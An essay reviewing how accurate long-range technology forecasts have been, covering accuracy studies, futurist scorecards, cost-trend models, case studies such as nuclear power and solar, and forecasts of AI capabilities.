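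If they gave each innovation a 90% chance and 45% came true, their average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.45. They would have scored 0.25 by giving every innovation a 50% chance. Muehlhauser adds that the book is unclear about how far, if at all, it was meant as a forecast.

### Whether accuracy falls with distance

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the accuracy of forecasts that named a year for a technical event depended on the forecasting method or on eight other attributes. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, which counts against the common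 belief that they are usually too optimistic.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years.

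*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), a later and larger study by one of Fye's co-authors, looked at forecasts at least ten years ahead and also covered subjects such as population, energy and the economy. Mullins took 761 usable forecasts from 16 reports and could establish what had happened for 435 of them. Forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, and forecasts about the economy were the least accurate. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did no worse than those for ten.

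This result and the earlier study's can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. Fye and colleagues found that accuracy dropped between forecasts of up to ten years and longer ones, and Mullins had no forecasts shorter than ten years to compare. The 30% rule also allows longer forecasts a wider window, from six years for a ten-year forecast to 18 years for a 30-year forecast, which could hide a loss of accuracy.

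The rule can also count a wrong forecast as a success. A 1972 forecast in Mullins's collection predicted that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level that year was about 370, and it reached 380 around 2005. The rule allows a 28-year forecast to be eight years late, so this one would count as a success. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, pointed to counterintuitive judgements of this kind and advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.

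Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, studied forecasts that the others had hardly tested and reached a much more favourable verdict. They took 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists made 637 assessments, scoring each prediction from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true", with partial credit in between. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view rather than averaging the scores, and gave extra weight to the people who knew the field best. They judged overall accuracy "quite high", though it differed sharply between technologies for handling information and those with physical effects.

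Kott and Perconti's test was easier to pass than Fye and colleagues'. A prediction counted as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in any technologically developed country had the system on sale, in experimental use, or built and proven in trials. If someone in 1996 had predicted a robot scout vehicle for 2020 and a company had begun selling one in 2005, Kott and Perconti would have marked the prediction correct, but Fye and colleagues would have marked it wrong because it came true 15 years early and their rule allows about seven.

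Kott and Perconti reasonably ignored how widely armies used a technology, since that depends on wars and budgets as well as engineering. Their result is therefore evidence about improvement, not practical returns. By the same test, a 1955 prediction that supersonic airliners would exist by 1980 would count as entirely right, although Concorde changed very little. Their choice of sources probably also raised the accuracy they found, because they left out forecasters whose predictions were too vague to check, and who may have understood the technology less well.

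### Why graders of famous futurists disagree

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well thoughtful people predict technology decades ahead. He asked the research firm Arb to score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction and became famous for their stories rather than for accurate forecasts. Arb searched about a third of their essays, interviews and other non-fiction. The table gives the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead, taken from Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. The last column is recalculated from his figures.

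| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out ambiguous ones | Share right, counting ambiguous ones as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky thinks Asimov did impressively because his predictions were detailed and far from obvious. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. But he wrongly expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground. Heinlein did badly. Only one of his 17 difficult predictions that Arb could settle came true. Overall, Karnofsky calls the record "fine". *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022) gives Arb's view that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible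 either".

Arb also separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about its effects on the economy or culture, and the difference in accuracy matters for AI. Across the three writers, about 51% of the predictions about capability were right, compared with 35% of the rest. The predictions about effects may have been harder, but we would also expect this gap if people can foresee a machine more easily than how others will use it.

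A software engineer gave a much harsher assessment after grading people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He found that Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who expects a Singularity, had been right in 4 of 59 predictions, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored about 3% and the business author Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others had written too vaguely to score.

Part of the gap comes from the graders' choice of forecasters. Many of the futurists on Wikipedia's list are famous for bold visions, and Kurzweil assumed that exponential progress would continue in almost every field. The same strict grader gave about 50% to Steve Yegge, a programmer who had made nine predictions about the software industry, mostly for the next five to ten years. But Yegge isn't a fair sample either, because the grader picked him from memory as someone with a good record. Karnofsky's choice may also be slightly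 biased, since a writer whose imagined future soon looked ridiculous might never have become one of the Big Three.

The rest of the gap comes from how strictly forecasts are graded, and Kurzweil's record shows how much this matters. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 86%. The strict grader got 7% from the same list that Diamandis had cited. In another project, volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a scale from "true" to "false". About 12% of the individual ratings were "true", but only three predictions had an average rating that rounded to "true", because a few lower ratings could pull an average down.

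One of Heinlein's predictions received three different grades. Around 1950 he wrote that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft through a radar network covering the continent. Arb first marked this as right, apparently because aircraft have autopilots and the US Air Force has had an airborne command post. A reader objected that no central computer flies the planes. Arb then changed the mark to "ambiguous", but the reader replied that it should be a miss. Each grade is defensible, depending on whether Heinlein meant automatic flight in general or the system he described.

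A single prediction like this hardly changes the total, but Arb marked 69 of the three writers' 458 predictions as ambiguous or near misses. The writers' combined score is 44% if these are left out, 52% if they all count as right and 37% if they all count as wrong. Graders also disagree about predictions that look settled. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model score some of Asimov's predictions by much the same rules. It agreed with Arb on seven out of ten and was generally harsher.

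The gap probably comes more from which forecasters were chosen than from how strictly they were graded. The strict grader thought Arb had marked some predictions as right when they were wrong or too vague to score. But he accepted that the three writers had done significantly better than the futurists he graded, even with near misses counted as failures.

### Why the scores teach less than they seem to

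Muehlhauser later reviewed the whole record for Open Philanthropy and concluded that it is hard to learn much of value from it. One reason is vague wording. In 1964 forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast would have to be. Others that year expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which that came true depends on whether wide access means thousands of users, millions or billions. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. A 1980 report predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but Mullins's team could not find a count for exactly that year.

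Most forecasters also gave no probabilities. Someone who gets half of their predictions right has done well if they gave each a 50% chance and badly if they gave each 90%. Karnofsky argues that people often confuse whether forecasters were overconfident with whether they made interesting predictions that had a reasonable chance of coming true. He thinks past futurists were overconfident but did make such predictions. The distinction is sound and fits Kahn and Wiener well. But whether a hit rate of 40–50% shows skill depends on how likely the predictions looked at the time.

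Hardly any of these studies can show how skilled the forecasters were, because they don't compare the forecasts with a baseline, such as a poll of ordinary educated people or a simple continuation of past trends. Kahn and Wiener's 45% success rate would be excellent if informed people in 1967 would have given their innovations a 20% chance on average, but poor if they would have said 60%. The economist Bryan Caplan reports that he has won all 23 of his settled public bets, but he mostly bets against other people's dramatic predictions. His record is good evidence that such predictions usually fail, but almost no evidence that he could have predicted a major development like the internet.

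Kott and Perconti describe an older study that comes closer to having a baseline. In 1981, forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen within 30 years and nine would not. They were right about 13. Someone tossing a coin for each would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably knew something. But a coin toss is a weak baseline, because someone who predicted that nothing would change might also have done well.

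The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems in his studies of political forecasting by asking experts precise questions with a fixed set of answers, so that he could compare their answers with random guessing. Muehlhauser found that expert accuracy declined less than he had assumed from the common claim that Tetlock's work proves it falls to chance within five years. The results Tetlock had published were also mainly for questions up to five years ahead, and they concerned elections, borders and budgets more than technology.

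### Forecasting from cost trends

Falling costs are easier to study than futurists' predictions, because a researcher can test a forecasting rule on old data without having to interpret a prediction's wording. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy and colleagues tested several rules on the cost records of 62 technologies. They fitted each rule to the early part of a record and checked how well it predicted the later part.

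The best forecasting rule was the experience curve, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles. A rule that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year did almost as well. The two are hard to tell apart because production tends to grow exponentially. If cost falls by 20% with each doubling and cumulative production doubles every two years, cost also falls by about 10.6% a year.

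J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how wrong the yearly rule is likely to be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. It falls by the same average amount each year, but a random shock pushes each year's change above or below that average, and later years do not undo the shock. In the simplest version, the variance of the error in the forecast logarithm is

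$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

where $K$ is the typical size of a yearly shock, $\tau$ is the number of years ahead and $m$ is the number of years of past data.

The first term comes from future shocks, which add up over $\tau$ years. The second comes from not knowing the true trend, which a forecaster estimates by averaging $m$ noisy yearly changes. An error in that estimate causes a forecast error proportional to $\tau$, so the variance it adds grows with $\tau^2$.

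Suppose ten years of data show the logarithm of a technology's cost falling by 0.10 a year, so the cost itself falls by about 9.5% a year. Yearly shocks to the logarithm are typically 0.15. The central forecast for twenty years ahead is $e^{-2}$, or about 14% of today's cost. The variance is $0.15^2 \times (20 + 40) = 1.35$, so the standard deviation is about 1.16. One standard deviation either side gives a range from $e^{-3.16}$ to $e^{-0.84}$, or about 4% to 43% of today's cost.

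| Years ahead | Years of past data | Central forecast (share of today's cost) | One-standard-deviation range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 61% | 40–91% |
| 10 | 10 | 37% | 19–72% |
| 20 | 10 | 14% | 4–43% |
| 20 | 40 | 14% | 6–31% |

The outcome should fall inside such a range about two times in three. The 20-year forecast based on ten years of data is useful because it implies only about a 4% chance that the technology will cost more than it does today, but it is very loose because the top of the range is ten times the bottom. Two thirds of the variance comes from uncertainty about the trend, which is why 40 years of data narrow the range so much. A new technology doesn't have 40 years of data, even if its cost has fallen steadily so far.

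Farmer and Lafond tested their method by making thousands of forecasts from past data, and the errors grew roughly as the theory predicts as the forecasts looked further ahead. This is much stronger support than a list of successful predictions. But people are more likely to keep long cost records for products that succeeded, so the method may look better on these data than it would on every new invention. The simple formula also assumes that the average rate of improvement stays the same, which cannot hold for a technology with little room left to improve. Even an accurate cost forecast doesn't show how much people will use the cheaper product.

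*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Jing Meng and colleagues, 2021) compares experts' past estimates of 2019 costs for six energy technologies with what trend models would have predicted from the data available at the time. The models' central forecasts were closer to the real costs, and their ranges included the real costs much more often. Experts' ranges tended to be too narrow.

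Mullins also found that trend analysis beat expert opinion, so a forecaster with good cost data should probably start from the trend. Both methods still underestimated progress in almost all of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policies and market changes sped up progress across the whole energy sector, which a model fitted to earlier years could not have predicted. The result is weak evidence that trend forecasts generally underestimate progress, because it comes from only six technologies that shared the same policies.

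## Why some technologies fell short of forecasts and others beat them

Accuracy scores don't show why a forecast failed, because they count both a machine nobody could build and one nobody would buy as misses. Individual cases can show whether the obstacle was physics, engineering, cost, weak demand or regulation. Nuclear power is the best-documented case, because official bodies published detailed forecasts for decades.

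### Nuclear power

Open Philanthropy quotes a 1967 forecast that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. These figures must be for nuclear power, although the wording does not mention it, because Euratom (1967), the Community's nuclear agency, expected about 4,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity in 1970, while Italy alone would need at least 28,000 megawatts of power stations of all kinds by 1975.

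Nuclear Engineering International's *Country averages as at end December 2000* lists about 88,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity in France, Germany and Belgium. Among the other three countries that belonged to the Community in 1967, the Netherlands had one small reactor, Italy had shut down all of its reactors, and Luxembourg had never built any. The six countries therefore had about a quarter of the forecast capacity.

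Forecasts for the whole world were further off. In 1975 Goodman and Krymm forecast in *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* that the world would have 3,600 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, enough for more than half of its electricity. (A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of one large reactor.) They were writing for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose own records show that the world had 351 gigawatts at the end of 2000, which supplied about 16% of its electricity.

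The table adds an American forecast that Goodman and Krymm cite, a later one by the IAEA, and a British government projection from Hansard (1978). The American outcome comes from the Energy Information Administration's *International Energy Outlook 2003* (2003).

| Forecast for 2000 | Expected gigawatts | Actual gigawatts | Expected ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six Community countries, 1967 | 370 | about 89 | 4 |
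| United States, 1974 | 850–1,400 | 98 | 9–14 |
| World, 1975 | 3,600 | 351 | 10 |
| United Kingdom, 1978 | at most 40 | about 12.5 | 3 |
| World, about 1980 | 1,030–1,650 | 351 | 3–5 |

*The World Nuclear Industry Status Report* quotes an even higher 1974 IAEA forecast of 4,450 gigawatts. That is exactly halfway between the agency's "most likely" estimate of 3,600 and its maximum of 5,300, so it probably wasn't anyone's best estimate.

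More recent information did not always improve the forecasts. In 1962, American nuclear capacity was forecast to reach 40 gigawatts in 1980. The forecast rose to 151 gigawatts by 1971 and fell back to 102 by 1974. Actual capacity in 1980 was about 52 gigawatts, so the 1962 forecast was the most accurate, and the 1974 forecast was about twice the actual figure although it looked only six years ahead. Resources magazine noted in 1967 that whenever the US Atomic Energy Commission revised its forecasts, the old upper limit tended to become the new lower limit. The forecasters were extending a real trend, since nuclear output grew almost ninefold in the 1970s, according to the IAEA.

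They also expected reactors to be cheap. In a 1954 speech, the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, spoke of energy "too cheap to meter" (Vernon and Dourado 2022, *Energy Superabundance*). In 1967 Euratom more cautiously put the cost of nuclear electricity at 4.5 mills (thousandths of a dollar) per kilowatt-hour, with 2.15 for building the plant, 1.70 for fuel and 0.65 for running it. At that cost, nuclear power would be cheaper than coal and oil power if those fuels cost more than $9 for the energy in a tonne of coal, and Euratom expected them to cost at least $10.

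That margin was too small to absorb the rise in construction costs. According to figures the Congressional Budget Office published in 2008, the 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times their original estimates. If Euratom's reactors had also cost three times as much to build as estimated, their electricity would have cost 8.8 mills, nearly double the estimate. Oil prices quadrupled in 1973–74, which made nuclear power look cheap again. Goodman and Krymm calculated that fuel savings would repay a reactor's extra building cost within three or four years.

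Writers disagree about why reactors became so expensive. The physicist Bernard Cohen, in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), blamed American regulators for changing the safety rules while plants were under construction. Builders had to redo finished work, and every delay added interest costs. Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian, in *Light Water* (1978), put more of the blame on manufacturers, who had sold early reactors at a loss to win customers. Buyers mistook those prices for the real cost.

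American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, to which some people date the end of the boom, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020) that indirect costs such as engineering and supervision caused 72% of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. This finding is consistent with blaming either strict rules or bad management, because both create work for engineers and supervisors.

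France built far less nuclear capacity than it planned, even though its government strongly supported nuclear power and one state-owned utility ran the programme. Global Chance, a group critical of nuclear power, reports that planners in the late 1970s wanted 158 gigawatts by 2000, but France had about 60. In 1973 they had expected the country to use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used around 430.

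Weak electricity demand contributed to the shortfall worldwide too. Goodman and Krymm expected nuclear plants to make up nearly 40% of all generating capacity, which implies a total of about 9,000 gigawatts. The actual total in 2000 was about 3,500 gigawatts, of which nuclear plants made up 10%. Their nuclear forecast was therefore about ten times too high, with weak demand accounting for a factor of about 2.6 and nuclear power's smaller share for a factor of four. High costs explain much of that smaller share, and regulation explains some of the costs, though how much is disputed. Hundreds of reactors worked, so physics was not an obstacle.

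Goodman and Krymm had named most of these risks, including finance, licensing and public opposition, but still wrote of "the certainty that nuclear power will play a decisive role". They could not say how large the risks were, so the risks hardly changed their central estimate.

### Supersonic flight

In the 1960s the US Federal Aviation Administration expected airlines to buy about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service. The Soviet Union's Tupolev Tu-144 made 55 passenger flights, and Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, before the company had built one.

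Concorde flew for 27 years, so engineers had clearly solved the basic problem of supersonic passenger flight, but the aircraft was expensive to run. Flying faster than sound creates shock waves, which add drag. At cruising speed, Concorde's wings produced about seven units of lift for each unit of drag, compared with about 17 for a Boeing 747, and it burned several times as much fuel per seat. Oil prices rose just as airlines were deciding whether to buy it, which made it far more expensive to run.

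Eli Dourado and Samuel Hammond, in *Make America Boom Again* (2016), blame regulation instead. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise, which closed coast-to-coast routes. The ban shrank the market, but it did not apply over the Atlantic, where Concorde often flew half full, so it cannot be the whole explanation. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to repeal the ban. If companies then sell many supersonic airliners, Dourado and Hammond's account will look much stronger.

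Low sales also kept the price high. In the 1930s, aircraft makers became the first to measure an experience curve when they found that the labour needed for each plane fell by about 20% every time total production doubled. If Concorde's whole cost had followed that rule, building about 170 planes instead of 20 would have halved the cost per plane. Airlines would not order that many until the price fell, and a larger production run would still not have reduced the fuel bill.

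Vernon and Dourado describe evidence that people spend a little over an hour a day travelling however fast they can go, and use extra speed to go further. If so, faster flights could lead to many more long trips, as long as fares were reasonable. Concorde was fast, but its fares were too high, so its failure is weak evidence that people do not value speed.

### Space settlement

The physicist Gerard O'Neill, in *The Colonization of Space* (1974), proposed a rotating space colony that could house 10,000 people as early as 1988. Luu, the software engineer who strictly graded well-known futurists, quotes a bolder forecast from 1981, in which O'Neill thought reusable vehicles of the 1990s could take several hundred million people a year into space and back, and that by about 2010 there would be many colonies, with more being built every year.

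In 2010 the International Space Station had a regular crew of six. Carrying 300 million people a year, at 100 passengers per flight, would take more than 8,000 flights a day. There were about 260 orbital launches worldwide in all of 2024.

The immediate obstacle to space settlement was cost. O'Neill's early plans relied on cheap flights by the Space Shuttle, which NASA had expected to launch about 50 times a year. It flew nine times in its busiest year, and each flight cost about $1.5 billion over the whole programme. SpaceX's reusable rockets have since cut the price of reaching orbit more than tenfold, yet nobody has begun a settlement. Companies have mostly used the cheaper rockets to launch satellites, which earn money.

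A settlement would also need something to sell. O'Neill expected colonists to build solar power stations in orbit and beam electricity to Earth, and thought this could begin by 2000. Solar panels on the ground have become so cheap that the plan is now hard to justify. No one has built a sealed habitat that could support thousands of people for years, so engineering problems might have stopped O'Neill's colonies even if transport had been cheap.

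### Molecular nanotechnology

Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build objects by putting atoms in chosen places. Assemblers would also copy themselves, making manufacturing extremely cheap. Drexler wrote that they would take years to arrive but seemed almost inevitable. This forecast is too vague to score exactly, but forty years later nobody has made an assembler that can build a wide range of products.

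The obstacle may be physics. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001) that a machine could not control a chemical reaction atom by atom. Every atom near the reaction affects it, so the machine would need more "fingers" than would fit in the space, and atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had not proposed such fingers, and that living cells already contain ribosomes, molecular machines that build proteins from instructions.

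Ribosomes show that molecules can build other molecules, but they work in water and make only chains of amino acids, which is much less than Drexler promised. *A Matter of Size* (2006), a US National Research Council report, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or accurately systems like those he proposed might work.

Drexler says molecular assemblers were never built because hardly anyone tried. In *Radical Abundance* (2013) he complains that the American government's nanotechnology programme spent its money on new materials and tiny particles instead of molecular manufacturing. Researchers have learned to fold DNA into chosen shapes and design new proteins, which supports his view that molecules can be engineered precisely. But funders may have avoided assemblers because chemists thought assemblers would fail. Cost and demand never became the problem, because nobody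 developed a product to sell.

### Inventions that experts dismissed

In October 1903 the astronomer Simon Newcomb published *The Outlook for the Flying Machine*, in which he doubted that people would ever fly in a machine heavier than air. One of his reasons was that an aircraft's weight grows faster than its wing area. If a designer doubles every dimension, the wings have four times the area but the machine weighs eight times as much, so flight should be harder for larger machines.

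The geometry is right, but lift also grows with the square of speed. The larger machine can support its weight by flying about 41% faster, and a good designer can make it lighter than simple scaling suggests. Eight weeks after Newcomb's article, the Wright brothers flew 260 metres. Airlines now carry nearly five billion passengers a year.

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in September 1933 that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the methods he knew. Physicists fired particles at atoms and nearly always missed, so they used far more energy than they released. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium. Each split atom releases more neutrons, which can split further atoms, so the reaction can sustain itself, as physicists in Chicago demonstrated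 in December 1942.

The historian John Jenkin argues in *Atomic Energy is "Moonshine"* (2011) that Rutherford took the possibility of atomic energy more seriously in private. If so, his public remark does not accurately reflect what he believed.

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Arthur C. Clarke used these two cases to illustrate different mistakes. Newcomb showed a failure of nerve, which happens when someone has all the important facts but will not accept what follows from them. He could have known about successful gliders and improving petrol engines. Rutherford showed a failure of imagination, which happens when someone reasons well from the known facts but does not allow for a vital one that nobody has discovered, in his case the splitting of uranium.

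Clarke's distinction between failures of imagination and failures of nerve is clear in hindsight but much harder to use in advance. Anyone with a doubtful proposal can say that its critics lack imagination, because an undiscovered fact could always make it work. A failure of nerve is easier to check, since others can ask which known facts a sceptic has left out.

Both terms also describe people who expected too little, so they don't explain what happened to nuclear power later. A leading physicist dismissed it in 1933, and within about forty years official forecasters were expecting ten times too much of it. The forum post *Futurism's Track Record* suggests why both mistakes are common. Its author's impression, based on wide reading rather than a count, is that educated opinion usually underestimates what will be technically feasible, while futurists judge feasibility better but are poor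 at predicting what will make commercial sense. The cases here fit that impression well.

### Solar power and genome sequencing

In 2009 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected in its main scenario that the world would have 244 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016 and had about 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024. The IEA says that its scenarios follow from existing policies and are not forecasts. That is a reasonable defence of one scenario, but for years the agency projected that annual installations would stay roughly level while they were growing fast.

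Energy models made a similar mistake about the cost of solar power. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Rupert Way and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast that cost would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection would have left costs at 77% of their starting level, but they fell to about 20%.

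Researchers also disagree about what made solar cheap. *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules* (Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik, 2018) found that research and development contributed most between 1980 and 2012, and that larger factories became nearly as important after 2001. Government subsidies, especially in Germany, created much of the demand for those factories' output. An engineer who understood solar cells perfectly could therefore still have failed to predict the boom because they didn't foresee the subsidies.

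A technology can also beat forecasts without having a large effect. Solar panels produced about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, less than nuclear plants did. Solar was growing much faster, but forecasters had expected far less of it.

The cost of sequencing a human genome fell even faster. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that it dropped from about $95 million in 2001 to around $500 in 2022. If it had halved every two years, as the cost of a transistor roughly did under Moore's Law, it would have been about $66,000 in 2022. Most of the extra fall came after 2007, when laboratories adopted machines that read millions of pieces of DNA at once.

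Some well-informed people did think sequencing costs could fall this far, as the institute's funding targets show. In 2004 it began funding research with the aim of a $100,000 genome within five years and a $1,000 genome within ten. Laboratories met the first target on time and came close to the second about a year after its deadline. These were goals rather than forecasts, and the funding helped to bring costs down.

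Medicine changed much more slowly than the price of sequencing. When President Clinton announced the first draft of the human genome in 2000, he said it would transform the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most human diseases. Doctors now use sequencing routinely for some cancers and rare disorders, but most treatments do not depend on it. Sequencing became 100,000 times cheaper, but reading a gene is only the first step towards a drug, and the price of the later steps did not fall nearly as much.

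### What the cases have in common

Nuclear power and supersonic flight worked, but they did not repay their costs often enough to spread as forecasters expected. Solar panels and DNA sequencing improved through repeated production, and their unit costs kept falling. A factory makes millions of nearly identical solar cells and can try out a change on a small batch. A sequencing company can sell a better machine within a few years. A reactor takes many years to build, so its designers learn slowly, and a mistake can cost billions of dollars.

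France's reactors are a good test of this pattern because the country built 58 of them to a few standard designs. *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) found that the later ones cost more per kilowatt than the first. Official figures published afterwards showed a smaller rise, but no fall. Repeated production is therefore not enough to lower costs. South Korea also built standard reactors, and *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that its costs fell, so builders can learn from experience even with technology this large and complex. France kept moving to larger designs, which may have cancelled out what its builders had learned.

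These eight cases show how a forecast can go wrong, but they are too few to show how often technologies beat or miss their forecasts. They are also well known because the misses were so large, and a technology that does about as well as forecasters expected rarely becomes a famous example. Open Philanthropy points out that people who believe in long-range forecasting usually list successes, while people who doubt it usually list failures.

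AI has features of both groups. Like solar panels, AI chips are made in factories in large numbers, and the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen quickly. Customers can also try AI without building anything. But the data centres that run it resemble power stations, because companies must pay for them years before they know how large the demand will be. In fields such as medicine and driving, AI also needs regulators' approval and the public's trust. The comparison with solar power is strongest for the AI that companies already sell. Forecasts of machines that can do every job are more like forecasts of Drexler's assemblers, because they depend on something that nobody has yet built.

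## How forecasts about AI have turned out

Since the 1950s, people have been forecasting machines that can do any mental work. As with older technologies, forecasts of AI's abilities, such as beating the world chess champion, should be scored separately from forecasts of its effects, such as how many radiologists hospitals will employ.

### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

In November 1957 the economist Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that machines could already think, learn and create. He and the computer scientist Allen Newell had recently helped write a program that proved theorems in logic. The published lecture, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), contains four predictions for the next ten years.

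| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s |
| A computer will write music that critics value | By the 1990s a program could write convincing imitations of Bach, but critics disagreed about their worth |
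| Most psychological theories will be computer programs, or statements about them | Many psychologists came to describe the mind as processing information, but few wrote programs |

The two clearest predictions took about 40 years to come true instead of ten. Simon and Newell were roughly right about the method, since Deep Blue also searched through possible moves. But it checked about 200 million positions a second, far more than any computer of the 1960s could. Its victory changed very little outside chess.

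Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the speech, but anyone who thought that a computer would never win at chess was more wrong than Simon. He and Newell also expected that "in a visible future" computers would handle the whole range of problems that people do. They gave no date, so this prediction cannot be proven wrong. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) judged that it was still some distance from coming true more than 60 years later.

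### When human-level AI would arrive

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions of when people would create human-level AI. The predictions differed widely, but most commonly put it 15 to 25 years away. They also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had already failed. If so, the public would learn almost nothing from an expert's date.

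Armstrong and Sotala's (2012) comparison with non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to how they had built and read a spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. The error does not affect the finding that forecasters disagree widely.

In the corrected data reported in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, people who made public statements predicted earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys, and researchers working specifically on general AI were more optimistic than other AI researchers. Forecasters' ages made almost no difference to their predictions, which counts against the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time for them to see it.

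The dataset has only six public predictions from before 1980, and as a group they were probably too early. But the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many researchers in the early 1970s, and most of them appear to have thought, correctly, that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. The field's reputation for wild optimism therefore comes partly from the people who chose to make public predictions.

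### Tests of recent capability forecasts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, and also asked them short-term questions about AI and other technologies. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on 38 of the 172 questions, the first whose answers became known. Both groups had thought the eventual results on four tests of AI were unlikely.

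| Result that AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results were not independent, because the same improvements in language models raised every score. The superforecasters' errors are therefore closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of getting all four.

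The same people expected too much of green technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology in general. The experts' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, 60 times the real amount. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than they would have by assuming either that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue.

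The institute later set up an expert panel called LEAP to make regular forecasts about AI. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and joined the panel in 2025, compares some of its forecasts with results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He says he was more optimistic than most when he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

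Todd blames part of his error on treating percentage points as equal steps. Suppose an AI system scores 2% on a test and its odds of solving a typical problem double every three months. Its score rises by about two points in the first three months. Someone who expected the same gain every quarter would forecast 18% after two years, but the score would be 84%.

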